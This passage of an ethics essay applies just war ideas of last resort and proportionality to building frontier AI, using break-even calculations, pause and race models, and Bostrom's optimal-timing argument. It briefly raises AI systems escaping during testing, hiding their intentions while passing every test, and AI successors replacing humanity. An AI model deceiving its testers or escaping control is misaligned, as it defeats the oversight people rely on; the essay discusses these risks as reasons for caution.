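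The third aim includes the technology itself, so it wrongly rules out every alternative in advance and automatically makes building the technology a last resort. By the same reasoning, a clinic that wanted to be the first to edit an embryo's genome could call editing a last resort, and a government that wanted nuclear weapons for their own sake could say the same of building them. If the clinic's real aim is to prevent an inherited disease, it has to consider embryo screening, and if the government wants security, it has to consider an alliance. So before anyone compares the options, the developer has to state an aim that doesn't include the technology and explain why that aim is important enough to justify the risk.

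Oberman (2017), in *War and poverty*, offers a way to choose between descriptions of an aim. A state that has lost territory to an invader might describe its aim as recovering the territory, or as recovering it courageously. Diplomacy could achieve the first aim but not the second, so war might be a last resort only on the second description. Oberman tests whether the state has any reason to care about what the longer description adds, and whether the addition is important enough that it could be worth fighting a war for. Showing courage fails the second test, so the state should use the first description.

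The same method works for technology. A company might say that it wants to cure a disease with a general AI system. Using such a system may matter to its investors, but it isn't worth risking a catastrophe for, so the aim that counts is curing the disease. The broader description isn't always the right one, though. Oberman allows that a state may care about recovering its own territory in particular, and needn't accept the return of a neighbour's territory as a substitute. A democracy might similarly argue that being ahead of an authoritarian rival matters in itself, beyond preventing accidents. That is a serious aim, but the democracy would have to show that it is important enough to justify the added danger.

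Oberman uses his tests against Hurka's claim about development aid. He imagines a state considering an intervention to protect up to a million foreigners from a violent regime. He describes the aim as protecting the lives and basic wellbeing of up to a million people, leaving out the regime and the victims' nationality, which the usual description mentions. He leaves out the regime because he thinks rescuers should care little, if at all, about what kind of threat people face. If someone could save either 100 people from an arson attack or 101 from a fire started by lightning, they should save the 101. Nationality is also irrelevant because the state has no special tie to these foreigners. Relieving poverty could achieve this broader aim too, so it becomes an alternative to the war.

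Oberman agrees that poverty relief can't secure territory, deter aggression or preserve a state's independence, so his conclusion doesn't make aid an alternative to wars with those aims. He and Hurka disagree mainly about rescue. Hurka would count only the good of stopping the target regime's crimes, while Oberman asks why saving the same number of people from hunger would be any less good. People who find Oberman's fire example convincing will have trouble keeping Hurka's restriction in rescue cases.

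A developer that describes its aim broadly has more alternatives to consider. Amodei wants the overall risk from AI to be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. If that were the company's only aim, its alternatives would include studying the safety of other companies' models and campaigning for an agreement, without building frontier models of its own. Anthropic could reply that these would reduce the risk less, which might be true, but it would then be comparing alternatives and couldn't claim to have none.

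Most developers have several aims and can argue that only their own project serves all of them. Hurka expects that the alternatives to a war will often achieve only some of its goods, or achieve them to a lesser degree, so he compares each option's overall balance of good and harm. By this method, an alternative that gives up one of the project's benefits can still be better if it is much safer. A developer can also combine alternatives. For example, a developer that wants to cure disease and stop a rival might achieve both by building a drug-design system and negotiating an agreement, though neither would be enough alone.

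Uniacke adds that judging necessity takes two steps, asking first whether any force is necessary and then whether the proposed amount is. A developer could complete the first step by showing that only AI would achieve its aim. It would still have to show that it needs a system this powerful, and needs it this soon.

### Whether last resort adds anything to proportionality

If last resort only compares benefits and harms, it resembles proportionality, and some philosophers, including Aloyo, think just war theory doesn't need both. Aloyo considers four versions of last resort and rejects three because they would require the deadlier sanctions in his example. The fourth, which he finds in Lango and Simon Caney, avoids this by comparing how much harm the options would do.

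But he thinks the fourth version is redundant. As he reads Hurka, proportionality already has two parts. A war's expected benefits must outweigh its expected harms, and if several options meet that requirement, the government must choose the least harmful one, other things being equal. The second part forbids the same wars as the fourth version of last resort, for the same reason, so theorists can drop one of them.

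Aloyo would rather keep proportionality than last resort. He says the different versions of last resort give contradictory instructions. He also thinks the name is misleading, because the best version doesn't require war to come last in any sequence. Proportionality also usually depends on whether the people harmed are innocent or liable, so an option that harms more people overall may be better if it harms fewer innocent ones.

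Much of this dispute is about terminology. Hurka says that proportionality can incorporate last resort, but only by adding a second calculation that compares the war with its alternatives. A developer that accepted Aloyo's proposal would still have to do both calculations, but would give no special preference to peaceful or cautious options. A pause would have to do better than the project on expected harm to innocent people.

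In *Reply to Critics*, Steinhoff (2023) defends the related position that proportionality and necessity are separate conditions in self-defence but must be merged in just war theory. Uniacke quotes an earlier book in which Steinhoff says that a means that isn't reliable enough is "thus disproportionate".

Uniacke thinks this is a confusion. In her main example, children are suffering from heat exhaustion in a locked car, and she could smash the window with somebody's valuable antique war club. Damaging the club is clearly proportionate, since the children matter much more. If she also has a brick that would break the glass at least as well, using the club is unnecessary but still proportionate. If she smashed the window to retrieve wilting flowers, the damage would be disproportionate whichever tool she used.

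She expects Steinhoff to answer that using the club is disproportionate compared with using the brick. She replies that this changes what is being compared, because proportionality compares the damage with the plight of the children, while necessity compares one tool with another. She also says that the two judgements differ in kind, since judging whether a tool will break the glass in time is mostly prediction, while judging whether the children matter more than the club is a moral judgement.

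The brick is an easy case, because using it sacrifices less and it works at least as well. Uniacke also considers a screwdriver, which might break the glass but is much less reliable than the club. She treats the choice between the club and the screwdriver as mainly a prediction too, though she grants that it includes judgements about acceptable risk. This is less convincing. Even if she predicts that the screwdriver would work half the time and the club nine times out of ten, she still has to decide how much extra risk to the children is acceptable to save the antique club. This is the same kind of trade-off as in Lazar's case of disarming or shooting, and it depends on the value of the club and of the children's lives. Steinhoff is at least right that the same values affect both judgements.

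Alternatives to a dangerous technology are usually better in some ways and worse in others. A treaty may be safer than racing ahead but less certain to stop a rival, so comparing them requires value judgements as well as predictions. Uniacke's distinction is still useful because people can settle some of the predictions separately. Two people who disagree about how much a cure is worth can still investigate together whether a narrower system would find it, or whether inspectors could detect cheating on an agreement. If they only discuss whether the project is proportionate, they may never get to those questions.

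Uniacke also cites *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which the judgements about necessity and proportionality differed. Two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came and that the boy would have died before them, but the court rejected their claim that the killing was the lesser evil. A necessary act can therefore be wrong because it is disproportionate, whereas using the club when there is a brick is wrong because it is unnecessary.

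Hurka agrees that a war can pass either the necessity test or the proportionality test and fail the other. But on Lazar's definition, any necessary harm is also proportionate as long as Defender has at least one proportionate option. He usually does, since he can refrain from doing any harm. If shooting Attacker is disproportionate, the extra protection doesn't justify the extra harm compared with doing nothing, so shooting her is also unnecessary.

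The two views differ over which alternatives count. Hurka counts only other ways of achieving the war's aim, which excludes doing nothing, so a terrible war can be a last resort if nothing else would achieve its aim. Lazar also counts doing nothing. Because a disproportionate war is worse than doing nothing, it can't be a last resort on his view.

Lazar describes a case in which Defender has no harmless option. Attacker is about to break Defender's wrist, and Defender's foot is on a pressure pad. If he leaves it there, a dart will kill her, and if he lifts it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. He should lift his foot, because that harms her less. But a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist, so Lazar thinks Defender can justify lifting his foot only as the lesser of two evils, not as self-defence.

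Developers are rarely in that position, because they can nearly always stop. Stopping may let a rival go ahead, but in Lazar's terms it is still the option of doing no harm and letting the threat arrive. Suppose a laboratory's experiment is the only one that would show how a virus could become more contagious. On Hurka's restriction, the experiment could be a last resort and still be wrong because the risk is too great. On Lazar's definition, it would be necessary only if the knowledge were worth the extra danger of running it.

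## Comparing options that can each fail

An alternative that might fail can still be a better choice than the dangerous project, which might fail too. A simple calculation, here with invented numbers, shows when this is true.

Suppose a safe outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, so the value of an option is the chance that it avoids catastrophe. A developer that proceeds now runs a 20% risk, so proceeding is worth 0.80. It could first seek an agreement with its rivals. If the agreement succeeds, researchers get time for safety work and the developer can then proceed at a 5% risk, which is worth 0.95. If the attempt fails, the developer has less time and more hostile rivals but proceeds anyway at a 25% risk, which is worth 0.75.

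If p is the chance of success, trying for the agreement is worth 0.95p + 0.75(1 − p). This equals 0.80 when

p = (0.80 − 0.75) / (0.95 − 0.75) = 25%.

This is the break-even probability, the chance of success above which trying the alternative is better than proceeding at once. Trying the alternative is worth 0.83 if it has a 40% chance of success, but 0.77 if it has a 10% chance, in which case the developer does better to proceed.

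The numerator is the loss from failure, or how much worse the situation becomes if the attempt doesn't work. The denominator is that loss plus the gain from success compared with proceeding. Here the loss is 0.05 and the gain is 0.15, so trying for an agreement needs only a one in four chance of success to be as good as proceeding. It can therefore be a mistake for a developer not to try for an agreement, even if it will probably fail.

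### How the break-even probability changes

The answer depends heavily on the other figures. Each row of this table changes one thing about the example.

| Change | Value if the attempt succeeds | Value if it fails | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Failure leaves the risk at 20% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Failure raises the risk to 40% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Delay costs 2% of the value either way | 0.931 | 0.735 | 33% |
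| Success lowers the risk only to 15% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 50% |

If failure would leave someone no worse off, any chance of success justifies trying. A developer is roughly in this position if it asks its rivals to negotiate while it keeps working.

If failure doubles the risk to 40%, the agreement has to be more likely than not to succeed. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses how attempts to restrain AI could backfire. A badly designed limit could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer, or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. International inspectors might also need to see a country's most sensitive designs to judge whether its systems are safe. If those designs leaked to a rival's secret project and the agreement then collapsed, the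 rival would be closer to its goal than before.

The 57% figure applies if the developer goes ahead after the failure, even at a 40% risk. Stopping might be better. If the developer's rivals would then build the technology at a 30% risk, stopping is worth 0.70, and the break-even probability falls from 57% to 40%. So the loss from a failure depends partly on what the developer would do next.

It also matters how an agreement fails. Suppose that a refusal leaves the risk at 20%, but a rival that signs and then cheats raises it to 40%. The offer then reduces the risk only if a rival that signs is more than 57% likely to comply. A high chance of cheating may therefore be a reason not to make the offer, but a high chance of refusal is not, because a refusal would leave the risk unchanged.

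Even a successful delay can do harm, because patients wait longer for treatments and other dangers continue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's timing models estimate this harm for people alive today. Carlsmith's rougher calculation uses the share of people who die each year, about 0.75%, and his estimate of the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he concludes, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and the higher figure to those who care mainly about people alive now. His figures assume an idealised pause that everyone observes and that has no side effects, so they leave out the harm from a failed attempt.

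The last row of the table is about how much the extra time would help. If researchers made so little progress that a successful agreement lowered the risk only to 15%, the agreement would need a 50% chance of success. If they made no progress, no chance of success would be high enough. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown in any plan to slow AI down, because nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the danger.

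In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger from its models every 2.9 months, and would need at least 17.2 months to bring its final model under a fixed monthly limit on risk. If the research were half as productive, the lab would need at least 34.4 months. The scenario allows only 30 months for all of development, a deadline meant to keep a rival from overtaking the lab.

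### Where the two readings disagree

Suppose the original figures hold and the agreement has a 20% chance of success. Trying for it is worth 0.79 and proceeding is worth 0.80, so the comparative reading favours proceeding. But a try-first rule that counts 20% as a reasonable chance requires the developer to negotiate.

A supporter of the try-first rule could reply that nobody can reliably tell a 20% chance from a 30% one, and at 30% negotiating would be better, at 0.81. This is a good reply when a failed attempt adds little risk. But if failure raised the risk to 40%, trying at a 20% chance would be worth only 0.67, and a developer who followed the rule would accept 13 percentage points of extra risk.

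### Pausing alone

A developer can pause without an agreement. Suppose that the risk is 30% (0.70) if rivals continue and 5%, as before, if they follow the developer's example. The break-even probability that they follow is (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 40%. This is higher than the 25% for the agreement because the risk is higher if rivals ignore the pause than if negotiations fail.

Pausing alone doesn't always give up the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, not six, because about four-fifths of its progress at first comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. So the leader can pause for up to a year to do safety research and still be ahead when it resumes.

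In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months. The unilateral pause is better than racing even if the follower never joins, so the break-even probability of the follower joining is zero. A joint pause of the same length is only slightly better, at 27%. But a joint pause can last longer without the leader losing its position, and a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%.

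These figures come from a model with assumed inputs, several of which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 7% figure also depends on the danger ending for both countries as soon as one of them finishes development, perhaps because the winner protects everyone. If the other country kept developing until it finished too, the same 24-month pause would leave the risk at 79%.

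Other kinds of unilateral restraint can raise global risk in the same model. If the calculation leaves out the follower, a monthly limit on risk in the leading country lowers the risk from that country's own AI from 75% to 65%. When the follower is racing, the limit raises global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development, when the systems are most dangerous, and the follower can catch up. A developer comparing its options therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of restraint, including when it would start and how long it would last.

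### Finding out before deciding

So far the developer has known that proceeding carries a 20% risk. Suppose instead that the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, and that not building is worth 0.70 because rivals will carry on. The average risk is still 20%, so proceeding without investigating further is still worth 0.80.

If the developer finds out the true risk first, it can build if the risk is 5% and stop if it is 35%. Building is worth 0.95 in the first case. In the second, stopping is worth 0.70 and building only 0.65. Finding out first is worth (0.95 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.825. The extra 0.025 comes from being able to stop in the bad case, not from any change in the technology's safety.

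This is an example of what economists call quasi-option value. According to *Metis AI* (2026), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping the ability to act differently later is valuable in itself when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. An expected-value calculation underrates this value if it treats the decision as a one-time choice. Similarly, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reports that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before making an investment it can't undo.

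Waiting doesn't always create an option worth having. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* lists three requirements from earlier research: a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible losses, and a meaningful decision still to make.

Competition threatens the first of these. If rivals used the waiting time to get ahead, and building later carried 5 percentage points more risk as a result, finding out first would be worth (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80, which would erase the whole benefit. Proceeding at once is also better if delay loses more than about 3% of the value for any other reason. In Gan's model, a pause removes the danger of moving to a stronger AI system, but the danger from the current one continues, though it shrinks as safety research advances.

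The third requirement fails if nothing the developer could learn would change its decision. Suppose its test for the true risk is right 80% of the time. After a bad result, the risk is probably 35% but could still be 5%, so building has an expected value of 0.71, slightly more than stopping. The developer would build whatever the result, so the test is worthless. To be useful, the test must be right more than about 83% of the time. A company that announces a pause for evaluation should therefore be able to name a result that would make it stop.

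Some dangers only become apparent when people use a technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* argues that if regulators learn about harms this way, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible. In the invented example, a limited release that revealed the true risk would be worthwhile even if the release itself had a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, since 99% of 0.825 is about 0.817. But the developer must be able to withdraw the technology afterwards, which is possible with a hosted AI service but not with an escaped virus.

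Other options lie between building at once and waiting to find out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best for society when people can learn about a technology's risks over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a model in which people learn both by using a technology and by waiting, and restraint today preserves the option of halting later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. The paper argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because continued development taught people a great deal. Amodei also thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, though he supports it now.

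### What the calculation leaves out

People usually disagree about the probabilities. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka says such judgements can never be completely precise, because people have to compare a war with alternatives that never happened, which they can estimate only roughly even after the war is over. The break-even probability is still useful because people don't need to agree on an exact estimate. If the break-even probability is 25%, someone who puts the chance of an agreement at 40% and someone who puts it at 70% should both want to try. If their estimates are 15% and 40%, they at least know which disagreement to investigate.

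The chance of success also depends on what the developer does. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence, with a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if you expect the other country to, but if you expect it to hold back, you may do better to hold back too, even without an enforceable agreement. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

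In Carlsmith's example, a country concerned only with avoiding extinction does better to hold back if the chance that the other country will also hold back is above 20%. The threshold could be much higher for a country that also cares who shapes the world afterwards. But Carlsmith warns that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. If each government assumes that the other will race, both will race, and each will think it was right. He also notes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might rush whatever anyone else did, so the optimistic model wouldn't apply to it.

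Verification can also change the odds of an agreement. In one of Gan's examples, cheating gets easier as a joint pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing. A follower that broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. Monitoring has to become more intensive as a result, and eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it. On Gan's assumed figures, that happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to begin. A developer that estimates the odds of an agreement should include what it could do to improve them, such as paying for better inspection.

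The calculation also leaves out the extra weight Hurka gives to harm that an agent causes. Suppose the whole 20% risk would come from the developer's own project, and the 30% risk from its rivals if it paused alone. If harm the developer causes counts more than one and a half times as much as harm it fails to prevent, pausing alone is better than proceeding, even if the rivals certainly won't follow. It is unclear whether the weight should be that high. Hurka says many moral views allow someone to kill an innocent person directly only if this saves vastly more people, perhaps a hundred or a thousand. For harm that people cause without intending it, he thinks just war theory applies a much smaller extra weight. The smaller weight seems relevant here because a developer doesn't intend a catastrophe, but Hurka doesn't give a figure for it.

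The option with the highest value may still be wrong. If the agreement had only a 10% chance of success, proceeding would be worth 0.80, compared with 0.77 for negotiating and 0.70 for stopping. But proceeding would impose a 20% chance of catastrophe on people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar suggests first using proportionality to remove any option that would be wrong even if the only alternative were to do no harm, then using necessity to choose among the rest. Proceeding passes the first stage only if lowering the overall risk from 30% to 20% justifies the developer in creating a 20% risk itself. If it doesn't, and negotiating fails the first stage for the same reason, the developer should stop, even though stopping has the lowest value.

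## The case for proceeding without a long delay

The calculations so far have mostly left out the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If a new technology could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to tens of millions more deaths.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about AI that far exceeds human abilities. He is partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI because they think everyone will die if anyone builds it. He replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

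### The simplest model

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average without it. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

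(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general version allows life to get better as well as longer. Launching is better when x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If quality of life doubled, the limit on x would rise to 98.6%.

The limit depends much more on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turned out to be too hard to cure, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

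The 97% figure is the risk below which launching at once gives a longer average life than never launching. It doesn't mean that a 96% risk is acceptable. The model, like Anthropic's "calculated bet", includes only two options, and whether launching is a last resort depends on the options in between, such as pausing or negotiating.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model adds the option of launching later, after more safety research. He assumes that this research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying at a constant rate. If p(t) is the risk after t years, launching then gives people an expected

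40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)) × 1,400

further years of life. The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%. But in the model 2.5% of people die each year, so someone's chance of living to benefit is 97.5% of 82%, or just under 80%, which is about the same as if the launch had happened immediately. The optimal delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of research removes five percentage points, and the optimal delay is 9.4 years.

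The best delay can be shorter if research is faster, because the risk soon becomes low, or if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research made no progress at all, launching at once would be the best choice in the model, even at a 95% risk.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. He first discounts future years by 3% a year, which makes people more cautious because the distant centuries they might gain count for less. Next he assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, so people lose more by waiting. Finally he adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, so he gives less weight to each extra year as a life gets longer.

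This table gives the best delay for two starting risks and two rates of safety progress, based on the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | 20% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 50% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 20% risk, halving each year | 50% risk, halving each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
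| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| With life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |
| With risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |

If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth a year, all four versions recommend launching immediately.

Launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. In the last version, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year is still 20.6% after the optimal wait of 8.4 years. If the risk halves each year, it falls to about 4% before launch.

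The assumed death rate also has a large effect. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by spreading deaths evenly over a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but most people die late in that period. The actual rate is about 0.75%, as in Carlsmith's calculation. At that rate, the chance of living to benefit in the first example rises from 80% to 81.4% with a one-year wait, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Using 0.75% in the basic formula increases the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. This is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but the choice of death rate can determine whether the argument supports a short delay or a long one.

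### Moving fast, then pausing before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI) but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow down later, once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, developers already have AGI. Research reduces the risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. If it starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years.

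Bostrom also considers a case in which AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety research removes only 5% of the risk each year until then. If the developer could choose how fast to go, the best strategy in his model would be to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At his assumed rates of progress, the launch would carry a risk of about 10%. If the developer took the full five years and then paused for the best length of time, the risk would be about 9%, but people would have waited four and a half years longer.

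In the model, the only harm from haste is the loss of some slow early research. In practice, developers in a hurry might choose a design that is harder to make safe, or skip work they can't easily do later. The plan also requires them to keep a finished system under control while they study it. If the system could escape or do serious damage during testing, a pause at that stage would come too late.

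Developers also have to be willing to stop. Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In a further model, he lets developers test the system as they make it safer and launch only when the results are good enough. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results allow an earlier launch, and the risk rises slightly.

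The main argument against a long delay still supports a pause in most cases. It doesn't justify moving straight from building a system to deploying it unless the risk is already low.

### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make things worse. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. If the rules exempt national security, armed forces may take over the work, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly afterwards, before people have had time to learn from weaker systems.

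The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, so such a pause would be short.

A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers he lists. A tightly enforced international ban might keep the work from moving elsewhere, but it could also become permanent or require an oppressive system of control. He is more open to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

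These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but he gives no probabilities for them, so they can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some also apply to proceeding, since a race can push AI towards military uses even without a pause. The objection that a pause would come too early has weakened since 2023, as Amodei's change of mind suggests.

### A pause that never ends

A pause might also never end. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its plans to keep nuclear power stations running for longer, and it went on to phase out nuclear power. An AI pause could also become permanent if governments kept renewing it, or if they demanded a proof of safety that no developer could provide. Such a demand is a serious danger because even an AI system that passed every test might be hiding its intentions. Governments would have another reason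 to extend the pause if they feared, as Bostrom does, a sudden advance when it ended.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes two more ways a launch could be postponed endlessly. People often care much more about immediate drawbacks than distant ones, so they might put off the launch each time the planned date arrived. Even if nobody changed their mind, the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with decades left to live. By the time they were old, others with their own reasons to wait would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries that it could happen under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

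Suppose, in his simple model, that launching now carries a 20% risk and a pause would reduce it to 10%. Leaving out deaths during the pause, people can expect 1,120 more years of life if the launch happens now, 1,260 if it happens after the pause, and 40 if the pause becomes permanent. The pause is better as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, that limit rises to 43%. The worry about a permanent pause is therefore strongest for people who expect enormous benefits from superintelligence.

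A government could reduce the chance that a pause becomes permanent by setting an end date, or by making the pause lapse unless legislators vote to renew it. It could also state in advance what evidence would be enough to resume. A later government could repeal a ban, whereas extinction is irreversible. The option to repeal would do little for people who died before it was used, but it matters a great deal to everyone else.

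### Who gains and who bears the risk

An average over everyone alive hides large differences between people. Suppose a year of research reduces a risk from 20% to 18%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is almost certain to survive the year, so waiting raises their chance of a long life from 80% to about 82%. For someone with a 10% chance of dying that year, waiting lowers that chance of a long life from 80% to 74%.

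Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for an early launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many of them have less time to wait. But this depends on who counts as worse off. If a life is considered complete at about 70, the young have the stronger claim to priority because they haven't reached that age, and the best delay becomes much longer.

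Bostrom rejects that view. He thinks people expect little from great age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly valued the time they had left, but that doesn't mean they would risk everyone else's lives to extend it.

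The models also assume that everybody gets the longer life. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and a 77% risk would be acceptable under the simple model. But the other nine-tenths would live no longer than before, and even a small risk of catastrophe would shorten their expected lives. Poor people could easily be among them, in which case the argument from priority to the worse off would count against an early launch unless poor people gained enough in other ways.

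*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes in a footnote that the risk in its model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would think it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. A defender can rightly answer that the model only measures life expectancy, and that killing selected people differs morally from allowing a technology to develop. But these points also mean that a developer can't justify the risk it imposes just by showing that average life expectancy would rise.

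### What people want besides a longer life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom limits his analysis to people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In a reply under the online version, he says he wouldn't endorse this perspective all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

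A critic of Bostrom's argument pointed out that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and that AI could help people understand the world. He thinks the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis.

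That wish could greatly change the answer. In his basic model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, launching after eight months gives people about 1,120 expected years. If they would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity more likely to survive, they could wait about 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

Another critic objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. The simple model does imply that a generation with 40 years left should accept any gamble that offers it more than a 3% chance of 1,400 years, even if losing means extinction. If every generation had reasoned this way and had such a gamble available, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

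*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though Binder called any such estimate very speculative. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than that. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer, presumably because such actors may deploy AGI as soon as the risk is low enough for them.

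### Whether the case for delay is biased towards humans

Some supporters of faster development argue that the usual case for a long delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. That case holds that extinction would destroy an enormous future, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth a long delay. The supporters reply that AI differs from an asteroid, because AI systems that replaced humanity might go on to build a civilisation of their own. If their lives could be as valuable as ours, a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally has no reason to prefer a human future. On this view, without a preference for humans, the interests of people alive today matter most, and those people might gain more from an early launch than from a safer one.

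A utilitarian can resist this by doubting that the AI systems would be conscious, or that they would care about anyone's welfare, including their own. Nobody knows whether they would, which is a reason to delay if researchers could learn more before anyone makes an irreversible choice. A utilitarian could also fear that badly designed AI would cause large-scale suffering, which would be worse than an empty future.

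People who aren't utilitarians can answer more simply that they value human civilisation for its own sake, and that they object to the deaths of everyone now alive however valuable the successors would be. The last-resort condition comes from a tradition that gives people rights against being killed, and it isn't weakened just because utilitarians might reject it. So the argument weakens one common case for delay, but it doesn't show that a developer may impose the risk.

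### A less dangerous route to a long life

If the aim is to save people from disease and ageing, superintelligence is a last resort only if no safer method would do it well enough. The alternatives include ordinary research on ageing, AI systems that only do medical research, and perhaps preserving people's brains until medicine can revive them.

Bostrom accepts that a safer route could change his answer. He imagines people becoming confident that, even without AGI, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safety research might then make sense, because the deaths during that time would be equivalent to less than ten years of deaths at today's rate.

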